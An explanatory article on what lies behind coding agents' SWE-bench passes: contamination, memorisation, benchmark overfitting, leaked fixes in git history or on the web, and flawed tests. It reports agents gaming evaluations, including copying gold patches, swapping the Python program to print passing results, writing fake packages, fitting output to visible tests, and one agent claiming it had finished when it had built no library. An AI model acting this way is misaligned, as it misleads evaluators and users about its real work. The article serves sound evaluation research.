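# Contamination, benchmark overfitting and plan compliance: judging why a coding agent succeeds on SWE-bench

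## What a SWE-bench score records and what could produce it

SWE-bench measures how well AI systems repair real software. Its tasks come from open-source projects on GitHub. For each task, a language model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and has to change the code to fix it. A program then runs tests on the changed code, and the score is the percentage of tasks on which every test passes.

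*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. The strongest models of 2026 solve about 95% of a cleaned-up subset. Better programming surely accounts for much of that rise, but a code change can also pass for reasons that have little to do with programming skill, and the score alone does not distinguish skill from those other reasons.

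### From bug report to verdict

Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the maintainers may accept, or "merge". They selected the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests with and without the rest of the change, and kept only the candidates that installed and ran properly and in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 task instances. Each consists of an issue report, the repository before the fix, and the tests. The maintainers' own fix, without its tests, is called the gold patch. The model sees neither the tests nor the gold patch.

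OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a good task. SymPy's `kernS` function turns a string of text into a mathematical expression, and a user found that it crashed on the string `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The few-line report contains the code that triggers the crash, the line of `kernS` where it happens, and Python's error message, which means the function tried to read the variable `kern` before giving it a value. Anyone attempting the task gets this report and a copy of SymPy.

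The pull request that fixed the bug added a test that checks whether `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. This is a FAIL_TO_PASS test because it crashes on the old code and passes on the repaired code. Grading also includes PASS_TO_PASS tests, which passed before the repair and must still pass after it. They catch patches that break something else, and the median task in the original benchmark has 51 of them. If a submitted patch gives `kern` a value before the code uses it, and SymPy's other listed tests still pass, the task counts as resolved. If any test fails, the task is unresolved and gets no partial credit.

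In the 2023 experiments, a model received the issue and some source files and wrote its patch in one go. Current systems work as agents. The model issues a command, such as opening a file or running a script, receives the output, and chooses the next command, until it submits a patch. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the prompt and the loop. SWE-agent, a common scaffold, has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks for errors, and a search tool. A score depends heavily on the scaffold as well as the model. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, got 33% from the model DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own tooling, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with the scaffold Agentless.

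An agent's trajectory is the record of its actions and their results. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one in which SWE-agent, running DeepSeek-R1, opens the buggy file, writes and runs a test that triggers the bug, edits the file, tries a broader test, edits again to cover corner cases, reruns the test and submits. In another, the agent looks through the repository, makes one edit and submits a patch that fails. The grade depends only on how the final patch does on the tests, so an agent that worked out a fix over forty steps gets the same mark as one that wrote the same fix from memory.

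### Verified and Pro

Many of the original tasks were unfair. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user asks why a function ignores its `copy` argument. The hidden test passes only if the code gives a deprecation warning in one exact wording, which the maintainers chose in a discussion the agent cannot read. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators therefore had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers labelled each task, and it was dropped if any one of them reported a severe problem. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remaining ones became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

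Annotators screening tasks for Verified rated every task on whether its tests would reject valid solutions. If they noticed that the tests would accept bad solutions, they could say so in a free-text field. Verified therefore protects much better against undeserved failures than against undeserved passes.

The benchmark is also a narrow sample of programming. All 500 tasks come from 12 Python repositories. Brand and Denain point out that the web framework Django alone supplies nearly half of them, and the five largest repositories over 80%. Annotators estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about nine in ten of the tasks in less than an hour each. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so their fixes have had years to spread through the public text that developers train models on.

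Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to be harder and less exposed to contamination. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in several programming languages, split into three sets. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 repositories. The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other repositories and stays private, so that the benchmark's creators can later check whether models have become overfitted to the public set. The remaining 276 tasks come from 18 private repositories that startups supplied. For the public and held-out sets, they chose only projects under copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who distributes derived software to share it on the same terms. They expect the licences to deter companies from training on the code, although nothing technical prevents it.

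Pro's tasks are also larger, with gold patches averaging 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines across 1.7 files in the original benchmark. No repository contributes more than about 100 tasks. Human writers added a list of requirements to each issue and named the functions and classes to create where the tests depend on them.

Because Pro and Verified differ in so many ways, a model's lower score on Pro does not show that its Verified score came from contamination. The same problem arises within Pro, where GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the startups' tasks. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of navigating enterprise code, but prior exposure to the public repositories would produce a gap in the same direction.

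### Where the scores stand at the end of 2026

R&D World (2026) collected these percentages in June from the developers' own documents:

| Model | Developer | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 95.5 | 80.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 95.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 93.9 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 88.6 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | not reported | 58.6 |

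The gap in the last row is deliberate. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop publishing Verified scores because many of the remaining tasks had faulty tests and models had seen some of the solutions in training. It recommended Pro instead. The best pass rate on Pro's public set then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

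Anthropic still reported both benchmarks in the middle of the year. It announced its newest models on November 9 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The benchmark table on the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2 under agentic coding and has no SWE-bench score. Independent groups still use SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks, though its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". The SWE-bench website shows by default a Verified ranking in which every model runs in the same small scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, so its scores are easier to compare than those reported by developers.

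Developers' figures also need care because a model may have memorised some of the problems. In *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, the blogger ddxgz quotes a footnote to the release of Claude Opus 4.7 in which Anthropic disclosed that its screens for memorisation had flagged some SWE-bench problems. According to the footnote, the model still leads its predecessor when those problems are excluded. This is reassuring about the lead, but it doesn't show how high the score would be without them.

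OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that one of its models often failed, and judged that 82 of them (59.4%) had defects that made them extremely hard or impossible to pass. A model that scores 95.5% fails only about 22 of the 500 Verified tasks, so it must have passed at least about 60 of those 82. The score alone doesn't show whether the model had seen the answers, whether it was good enough to guess from the surrounding code what the maintainers would have wanted, or whether the audit was too harsh. The last is possible because Brand and Denain had put the share of invalid tasks at only 5% to 10%.

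### What can lie behind a pass

The explanations below cover most of what can happen between the issue and the verdict. The examples are invented and all concern the `kernS` bug.

Problem-solving means that the agent derives its patch from the issue, the code and the results of its own commands. It runs the string from the issue, gets the crash, reads `kernS`, finds a path where `kern` is never assigned, fixes that path and runs the string again. An agent that also draws on general knowledge of Python or algebra libraries is still problem-solving, since every competent programmer has some of that knowledge.

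Contamination is the presence in a model's training data of benchmark tasks, their solutions, or successful trajectories on them. In the plainest case, the training data contains the gold patch. The agent receives the report, goes straight to the right line and types the maintainers' edit, although nothing it has looked at would have told it what to write. A model can also learn the answer from repository text, meaning later versions of the code, release notes or documentation. For example, a model that has never seen the `kernS` fix presented as a fix may have seen newer releases of SymPy in which `kernS` works, and it rewrites the function to match. GPT-5.2 did something close to this on a Django task, where its reasoning mentioned a parameter that only a later release introduced. Finally, the training data may include successful trajectories. If a developer trains a new model on runs in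 which some agent fixed `kernS`, the new model can repeat the commands from those runs, down to the file it opens and the test string it tries. Liu and colleagues single out this kind of training as a risk for Verified.

Memorisation is the model's ability to reproduce such task-specific content without deriving it from what it is shown. Contamination, which is a property of the training data, may or may not lead to memorisation.

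Benchmark overfitting is skill or habit that fits a benchmark's repositories, format or usual workflow and carries over poorly to other tasks. Overfitting to repositories is an obvious worry because so much of Verified comes from a handful of projects. An agent that has practised on hundreds of other SymPy bugs may find its way around `kernS` immediately but struggle with the same defect in a company's private algebra library. Overfitting to the task format is less obvious. The `kernS` report includes a runnable snippet and names the faulty line, so an agent that has learned to paste the snippet and patch the line will do well. The same agent would not know where to start if the bug were reported only as "some worksheets won't load".

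An agent can also overfit to a workflow. Scaffolds such as SWE-agent usually instruct the model to follow a standard plan, in this order: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch. A model trained on many such runs may repeat these steps on `kernS` whatever its instructions are. This overfitting is hard to notice when the instructions match the learned steps, because the model appears to be following instructions.

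Runtime leakage is solution information that the agent can find in the test environment during the run. For example, the version history in the agent's copy of SymPy might still contain the later change that repaired `kernS`, which the agent could find and copy. This can happen even if the model never saw the fix in training, and an evaluator can prevent it by removing the later history.

The last explanation is that the tests accept a wrong fix. Suppose that other strings with brackets also crash `kernS`, and that the agent, which has only the example in the report, adds a special case for strings that contain a division sign. The one new test uses a string with a division sign, so the patch passes even though the other strings still cause the crash. OpenAI found that in Pro too, some tests cover too little to catch incomplete fixes.

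A single pass can have more than one of these causes. An agent might recall from training which function to change and then work out the change for itself.

### Why contamination and overfitting need separate checks

Contamination and overfitting can each occur without the other. Jimenez and colleagues provided an early example when they trained their own model, SWE-Llama, on 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes. To keep test material out, they took all the pairs from 37 repositories that do not appear in the benchmark. But each training example had the form of a SWE-bench task: an issue, the files that needed changing, and a patch to produce. When the test supplied exactly the files that needed changing, the larger SWE-Llama resolved 91 tasks and Claude 2 resolved 110. When a keyword search chose the files instead, SWE-Llama fell to 0.70%, about 16 tasks, and Claude 2 to 1.96%, about 45.

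SWE-Llama's score fell far more when the format changed, as one would expect of a model fitted to the original format. The larger drop may also be because a weaker model copes worse with irrelevant files. Still, the comparison shows how a model could overfit to a benchmark without training on any of its test items.

A model can also be trained on a fix without benefiting from it. The `kernS` fix could be one change among many millions in a model's training data, and the model might still have to find the bug from scratch. Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before and after the start of 2023 and found that Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older ones and 4.23% of the newer ones. Any exposure to the older code seems to have helped little, though scores this low leave little room for a difference.

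Testing on fresh bugs from the same 12 projects would remove contamination by gold patches but leave every form of overfitting in place. Showing that a model can recite a gold patch does not prove that it needed the patch to pass.

An evaluator must therefore use the score and the trajectories behind it to determine which explanation holds for what share of the passes. Liu and colleagues claim that evaluators cannot tell without knowing how closely agents followed the plan they were given, because a correct patch may come from sound strategy, contamination or overfitting. They therefore measured plan compliance in 21,120 SWE-agent trajectories on SWE-bench Verified and Pro.

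## Ruling out leaks and faulty grading

An agent can pass a task because it found the fix in its working environment or because the tests accepted a wrong patch. An evaluator should rule out both before examining the model itself, since neither kind of pass is evidence about the model's memory or reasoning. Such passes also make later checks unreliable. If an agent copies the `kernS` fix from SymPy's version history, its patch will match the gold patch line for line, which an evaluator could mistake for memorisation. If the agent also ran the crashing string before and after its edit, it will score well on plan compliance without having worked out the fix.

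Tests can also fail a correct patch, which may lead the evaluator to look for a weakness that the agent doesn't have.

### Fixes left in the repository history

A project's version history records each change to the code as a "commit". When the benchmark's creators reset a repository's files to their state before the fix, the later commits, including the gold patch, stay in the copy unless someone deletes them. The agent can then read the fix with the ordinary tools programmers use to find out when and why a line changed. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the history is already on the machine.

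The SWE-bench team has since removed future commits from Verified's environments, but copies downloaded before the clean-up still have them. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports that the original SWE-bench Pro environments still contain the fixes.

How much the leak is worth depends on the model. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, ran 13 commercial models on all 731 public Pro tasks, in the original environments and in sanitised ones. The sanitised environments had the same files but no commits from after the starting point. Internet access was off in both, so apart from chance only the history could make a difference. They also tested four open Qwen models. Some of the results:

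| Model | Original (%) | Sanitised (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45 | 50.58 | −6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67 | 50.01 | −3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90 | 56.58 | −3.32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.57 | 57.45 | −1.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00 | 54.50 | +0.50 |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75 | 43.39 | −14.36 |

The scores of ten of the 13 commercial models changed by no more than slightly over a point, which is within chance variation. The other three fell further, and their trajectories confirm the cause. On 4.67% of the tasks, Opus 4.6 opened the commit that contains the gold patch and then passed. GPT-5.4 did so on 5.33%, more than its score fell, so it would probably have solved some of those tasks anyway. These figures are minimums, because an agent can also learn the fix from a neighbouring commit or a later release.

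Qwen3-Coder Next scores slightly above Opus 4.6 in the original environments but seven points below it in the sanitised ones. Gupta and colleagues also told the Qwen models to read a file's history before editing it. With this instruction, Qwen3.6 27B scored 66.81% in the original environments, compared with 49.68% in the sanitised ones without the instruction. This matters when comparing plans for an agent, because a plan that sends the agent into the history more often will look like a better plan.

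The leak in Pro also affected SWE-bench Multilingual, a sister benchmark with 300 tasks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes the same clean-up there. None of the eight models scored higher afterwards, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points.

### Fixes on the web and forged results

An agent with internet access can also look up the fix on GitHub. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, examined both routes. An AI auditor read 731 Pro trajectories from Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. By the auditor's count, the agent took the fix from the web in 57% of trajectories and from the Git history in 9%. When Cursor closed both routes, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

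Opus 4.8 would have lost about 55 points rather than 14 if it had needed the fix every time it retrieved one, so it could evidently solve most of those tasks unaided. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired version of the benchmark, reports a similar result. A frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked. A copied fix therefore doesn't prove that the agent was unable to solve the task, and the evaluator has to rerun the task in a sealed environment to find out.

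Published estimates of how much leaks inflate a score are a poor substitute for a rerun, because they vary with the test setup. Opus 4.6 lost almost seven points when Gupta and colleagues blocked access to the repository's history, but less than one point when Cursor blocked both the history and the web. Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompts, and the two tests also used different scaffolds. Cursor deleted the whole history, including older commits that an honest programmer might consult, so some of the drop in other models may come from losing legitimate help.

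An agent can also interfere with the grading. Pro's original grader ran in the environment the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues found that a scripted agent could get full marks without touching the source code by replacing the Python program with one that printed a passing result. Real agents interfered more subtly. When Gemini, Claude Opus 5 and the open model Inkling couldn't download a software package, they sometimes wrote a fake one that made their patches pass. The same patches failed when the researchers tested them in a fresh copy of the environment.

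### Tests that fail correct patches

OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 Verified tasks it audited, but this rate is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose those tasks, which are 27.6% of the benchmark, because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tasks are overrepresented in such a group, since even a very good agent can't reliably pass an unfair test. The review was careful, with at least six engineers looking at each task and another team rechecking every flaw they reported. If the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of Verified.

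Of the audited tasks, 35.5% had what OpenAI calls narrow tests, which accept only one particular implementation. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the goal is to make type hints appear in generated diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails immediately. Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three bugs in a single function, and the tests check all three even though the task describes only one. A further 5.1% had other problems.

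In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) estimate how many tasks across the whole benchmark have overly strict tests. They asked two AI models whether every reasonable fix for a task would pass its hidden tests, and flagged the task as too strict only if both said no. They flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of the public tasks in Pro. On tasks whose quality was already known, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

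Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the strict requirements and then regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. Looser tests let more patches through whether or not the originals were unfair. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of those came from five tasks, and in four of them, the patches they inspected had missed a case that the original test was right to check. The 61% therefore overestimates the share of patches that were wrongly failed, but the gap between 61% and 29% is large enough to suggest that strict tests reject many good patches. One weakness is that the model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges.

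In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of Pro that led it to withdraw its recommendation of the benchmark. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its repository, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers separately reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both figures could be too low because only the flagged tasks were reviewed this closely.

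### Tests that pass wrong patches

The engineers in that audit named low test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of Pro's tasks. Lax tests are hard to spot by reading, though, because the reader has to imagine a wrong patch that would pass them.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to strengthen the tests for each Verified task. The model first wrote tests for code that the gold patch affects but the existing tests never run. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to catch them. The researchers ran the enlarged test suites on 11,041 patches that had passed the official tests, all from the top 30 agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

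In one Django task, the code has to give a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The official test uses a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other kinds of password to text. They failed the new test, which uses a number as the password.

Some of the rejected patches may be correct. Yu and colleagues checked their own tests by hand and found that in 53 tasks these again required details of the gold patch. They corrected those tests. Dropping the 53 tasks instead would bring the number of rejected patches down to 1,683, about 15%. The password example is also open to doubt, because the issue asks for a reorganisation of the code and, as they summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. Engineers would disagree about whether the new test is a fair check of an obvious edge case or a wide test.

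AI-written tests that are good at catching errors tend to be too strict. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) compares tests from several coding agents, and the set with the best score for detecting wrong patches (88.57%) accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Excess strictness probably explains some of the 19.78%. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because in a sample of 100 rejected patches, Yu and colleagues found faulty logic in nearly half and an incomplete fix in about a third.

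The number of incorrect patches found among those that passed also depends on how thorough the added tests are. UTBoost, an earlier method for strengthening tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests, either. When Yu and colleagues ran new tests on 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the tests rejected at least one previously passing patch in 97 of them.

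METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid maintainers to review patches that agents had written for Verified tasks. The maintainers would not have merged many of the patches that passed the tests. However, maintainers can reject a working patch for its style, so their standard is higher than correctness.

### Why the two faults don't cancel out

Strict tests lower scores and hide ability, but they don't affect all models equally. Nothing in the pylint issue would lead an agent to the name `get_annotation`, but a model that has seen the real fix may remember it. Strict tests thus favour contaminated models, and GPT-5.2 did pass 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Lax tests raise scores and favour agents that stop at the first patch that seems to work.

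On the Verified leaderboard the two effects are of similar size. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lower the average agent's score by 14.6 points. If every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests counted as correct, each of the top 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or roughly 7 to 12 points. Because these effects offset each other, an agent's total could be about right even though many of the individual verdicts are wrong. That might be tolerable for a leaderboard, but not for an evaluator who wants to know why an agent passed particular tasks.

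### Patches fitted to visible tests

Agents can't see the official tests, so many write their own from the issue and edit the code until it passes them. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how reliable such tests are on 449 Verified tasks, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write both a patch and a test for each. The patch passed the generated test on 229 tasks, but 50 of those patches (21.8%) failed the official tests.

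The researchers then let the model see the generated tests while revising the remaining patches. Another 22 patches passed those tests, but 14 of them failed the official ones, which raised the overall rate to 25.5%. With the older GPT-4o, the rate rose from 33.0% to 35.9%. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) reports rates of 17% to 26% for SWE-agent with models of a similar age.

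Some of these failures may be due to faulty official tests. In the example that Ahmed and colleagues present, Django's admin pages show JSON, a common data format, in the wrong notation. The revised patch corrects this, but it shows a placeholder for values that can't be written as JSON, while the hidden test requires their plain text. The issue does not mention such values. Still, the results are a reason for caution about plan compliance, because the reproduction and validation steps of the standard plan rely on this kind of home-made test. An agent can carry out both steps and still submit a wrong patch.

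When newer agents can run the final tests themselves, they sometimes pass them without building what was asked. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild a data table as a reusable library, and graded the results with 222 tests. Agents without access to the tests passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the 11 runs where the agent used the tests, it passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those runs, the agent had written some of the tested behaviour into a demonstration page, and the corresponding parts of the library were unused or missing. One agent delivered no library but reported that it had finished.

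This experiment was small, with 18 runs on a single task, but it shows why the hidden tests must stay hidden. They may not if the agent has open internet access. Jain reports that one agent came across a copy of SWE-bench online that included the hidden tests and the gold patch.

### What to fix or exclude before going on

The evaluator should first delete every commit from after the starting point but keep the earlier ones, block all connections except the one to the model, and set up grading so that each patch is graded in a fresh copy of the environment. The agent should then attempt the tasks again.

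If a rerun costs too much, the evaluator can search the existing trajectories for signs that the agent opened later commits or fetched the project's code from the web. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a strict version of this check, which counts any successful run as a failure if it consulted the commit history in certain ways. A study of why agents pass would do better to mark such runs as unknown, since the agent may well have been able to solve the task without it.

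On Pro, the 642 tasks of V2 are a better starting point than the original 731. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the original tasks and discarded another 89. Where they revised a task's instructions, they had a second engineer solve it using only the text. Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the tasks in V2, so V2 hardly separates the best models. That matters less here, because an evaluator who wants to explain why agents pass needs valid passes more than a wide spread of scores.

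SWE-bench Verified has no comparable repair, so the evaluator has to separate the tasks with overly strict tests from the rest. These tasks should not count towards an agent's ability, but they are worth keeping as their own group because passing one may be a sign of memorisation. For the other tasks, the evaluator can run the SWE-ABS tests on every patch that passed, and should read any that fail before calling them wrong.

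## Testing whether the model already knows the tasks

Once the evaluator has sealed the environment and set aside the tasks with faulty tests, an agent can no longer copy a fix during the run, but the model may have learned the fix in training. Developers of the leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for the `kernS` fix. Researchers instead withhold information a programmer would need for the task and test whether the model can succeed without it. If a model names the right file in SymPy without being shown any of SymPy, it either saw that file in training or guessed well, and much of the dispute about these probes is over how much of the models' success guessing can explain.

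### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the text of an issue and the project's name, and asked for the path of one file that needed changing. The models saw no code or list of files. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file in the gold patch. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 scored highest at 76% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowest at 60%.

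The researchers asked the models the same question about other tasks. The table gives the range across the ten models. The last column excludes issues that contain file paths or import statements, since these can reveal the answer.

| Source of the tasks | All issues (%) | Issues without paths (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76 | 50–70 |
| Rest of the original SWE-bench | 57–71 | 50–65 |
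| Newer issues from the same 12 repositories | 43–59 | 31–50 |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 46–56 | 31–47 |

Liang and colleagues report a best result of 53% on the other projects, but their chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus. The gap between Verified and the other projects is large either way. Copying file paths out of the issue doesn't explain it, because the gap grew for all ten models when the researchers removed the issues that contained paths. It went from 21 points to 23 for o3, and from 13 to 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

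Knowledge of the project is a better alternative explanation. Anyone who knows that Django keeps the `ModelBackend` class in `django/contrib/auth/backends.py` can probably tell which file to change from an issue about `ModelBackend.authenticate()`. A model can learn the location from Django's source code without seeing the issue or its fix, and an experienced Django developer knows it too.

The newer issues from the same 12 repositories partly test this explanation. A model that just knew Django well should do about as well on a new Django issue as on an old one. The models scored 9 to 19 points lower on the newer issues than on the older tasks outside Verified, which fits the idea that they had seen the older issues together with their fixes. But files may have moved since the models were trained. Nobody matched the old and new issues for difficulty either, and bugs found later in a mature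 project may be harder to locate.

We can't learn much from two other comparisons in the same study because the sets of tasks differ too much. The models did far worse on a set of tasks in C# rather than Python, and on RefactorBench, whose task descriptions average 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 451 in Verified.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, asked for all the files that a fix would change. They compared Verified with 500 issues from five projects in BeetleBox, a collection of bugs for research on locating faults, and with recent issues from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that its creators keep updating. They also repeated the test with a list of the project's files in the prompt. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

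| Tasks | All files, issue only (%) | At least one file, issue only (%) | At least one file, with file list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65 | 73 | 84 |
| BeetleBox | 12 | 43 | 69 |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17 | 35 | 87 |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12 | 34 | 74 |

Much of the gap between 65% on Verified and 12% on BeetleBox for finding every changed file probably comes from the size of the fixes. On Verified, the model found at least one of the files 73% of the time, which is close to 65%, as one would expect if most fixes change a single file. On BeetleBox it found at least one 43% of the time, far more than 12%, so fixes there must often involve several files. The rates for finding at least one file are therefore the fairer comparison.

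With the file list, Claude 3.5 did slightly better on the January issues than on Verified, so the January issues were no vaguer about where the fault lay. Without the list, its score fell 52 points on the January issues but only 11 on Verified. The model evidently knew the layout of Verified's repositories so well that it hardly needed the list. It won't have that advantage in a company's private code, but knowing the layout doesn't amount to knowing the fixes.

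Developers have since replaced all the models in these two studies. Within the Claude family, accuracy on Verified rose from 60% to 73% between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but accuracy on the other Python projects also rose, from 47% to 56%. An evaluator therefore can't use these figures to determine how much a model of late 2026 has memorized.

### Completing code from memory

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models could reproduce the code itself. In one test, they deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked the model to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the output also occurred in the maintainers' version. Claude 4 Opus reached 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories and 13.9% on other Python projects. However, most of a repaired function is usually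 code that was there before the repair, so a model that remembers the library could produce a high overlap without ever having seen the fix.

The other test gave eight models only the lines before the changed code, without the issue, and asked them to continue. Each model exactly reproduced at least one changed passage on between 11.7% (o3-mini) and 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of Verified tasks.

These matches look like memory, because a model that hasn't been told about a bug can't reason its way to the repair. But a task counts if one passage matches, even if the patch changes several places, and that passage may be a single obvious line. Liang and colleagues didn't run this test on fixes that the models could not have seen, so we don't know how many of the matches are luck.

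Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, designed a completion test that checks whether a model was trained on a particular repository and accounts for lucky guesses. They choose snippets that occur several times in the repository, because models memorise repeated text more easily. They cut each snippet off just before a word that is rare in other repositories and hard to predict from the preceding text, then ask the model to supply that word.

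A model will sometimes succeed even on a repository that it has never seen. In Wu and colleagues' tuning experiments, the best setting for this chance rate in Python was about 8%. On 50 snippets, a model with no knowledge of the repository would then get about four right. The probability of getting *k* or more right out of *n* by chance is

*p* = Σ (from *i* = *k* to *n*) C(*n*, *i*) · *P₀*^*i* · (1 − *P₀*)^(*n*−*i*),

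where *P₀* is the chance rate and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* snippets out of *n*. With *P₀* at 0.08, ten or more correct answers out of 50 would happen by luck about once in 180 tries. The formula treats the snippets as independent, which they aren't quite, so the researchers removed near-duplicates first.

By this test, every closed model Wu and colleagues analysed had trained on all the repositories behind Verified. They then checked which gold patches were still present in the last version of each repository before the model's training cutoff. Model developers tend to train on recent copies of a repository, so a patch that survived until then was probably in the training data. Of the 500 gold patches in Verified, 326 were still present for the Claude 4 models and 351 for GPT-5. The full method separated seen from unseen material well on three open models with public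 training data.

This establishes probable contamination of about two thirds of the benchmark, with far better controls than the earlier probes had. It doesn't establish memorisation.

### Asking for the solution

The most direct probe is to ask the model what the fix was. OpenAI automated this in early 2026, using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every Verified task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns to try different approaches, including writing the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained.

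A questioner that knows the answer can easily give it away, so OpenAI had a second judge check the strongest cases for hints that revealed too much. OpenAI staff also read the examples that the company published.

One example is the task django-11451. Django's `ModelBackend.authenticate()` method, which checks a user's login details, was querying the database even when it had received no username. GPT-5.2 was given the task's ID and a fragment of the description, "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It named the right file and method, neither of which appears in the fragment, and wrote a patch that returns early `if username is None or password is None`, the exact condition in the gold patch. Any programmer could infer the username check from the fragment, but it contains nothing about passwords.

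OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but it puts the check in a different place. On some sites, people log in with an email address, which Django passes under a different name, and two lines in the method look for it there. GPT-5.2 put the check before those lines, where `username` is still empty, instead of after them as the maintainers did. With its version, nobody could log in to such a site with an email address. The model remembered much of the fix, but an agent that typed this patch from memory would still have had to read the surrounding code or run some tests to make it work.

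The Gemini example is stronger evidence that the model already knew the task. Given only the ID django-11099, the model described a bug that lets usernames end in a line break. It then reproduced both changed lines of the gold patch and their line numbers. The ID contains only the project's name and a number, so the model could not have guessed the bug or the fix from it.

The Claude Opus 4.5 example is weaker evidence than OpenAI suggests. In a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, the model quoted four lines of code and the comment above them word for word. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in the code that every agent attempting the task can read. The question had already described the behaviour the maintainers wanted to stop. The answer proves only that the model remembers Astropy's old source code.

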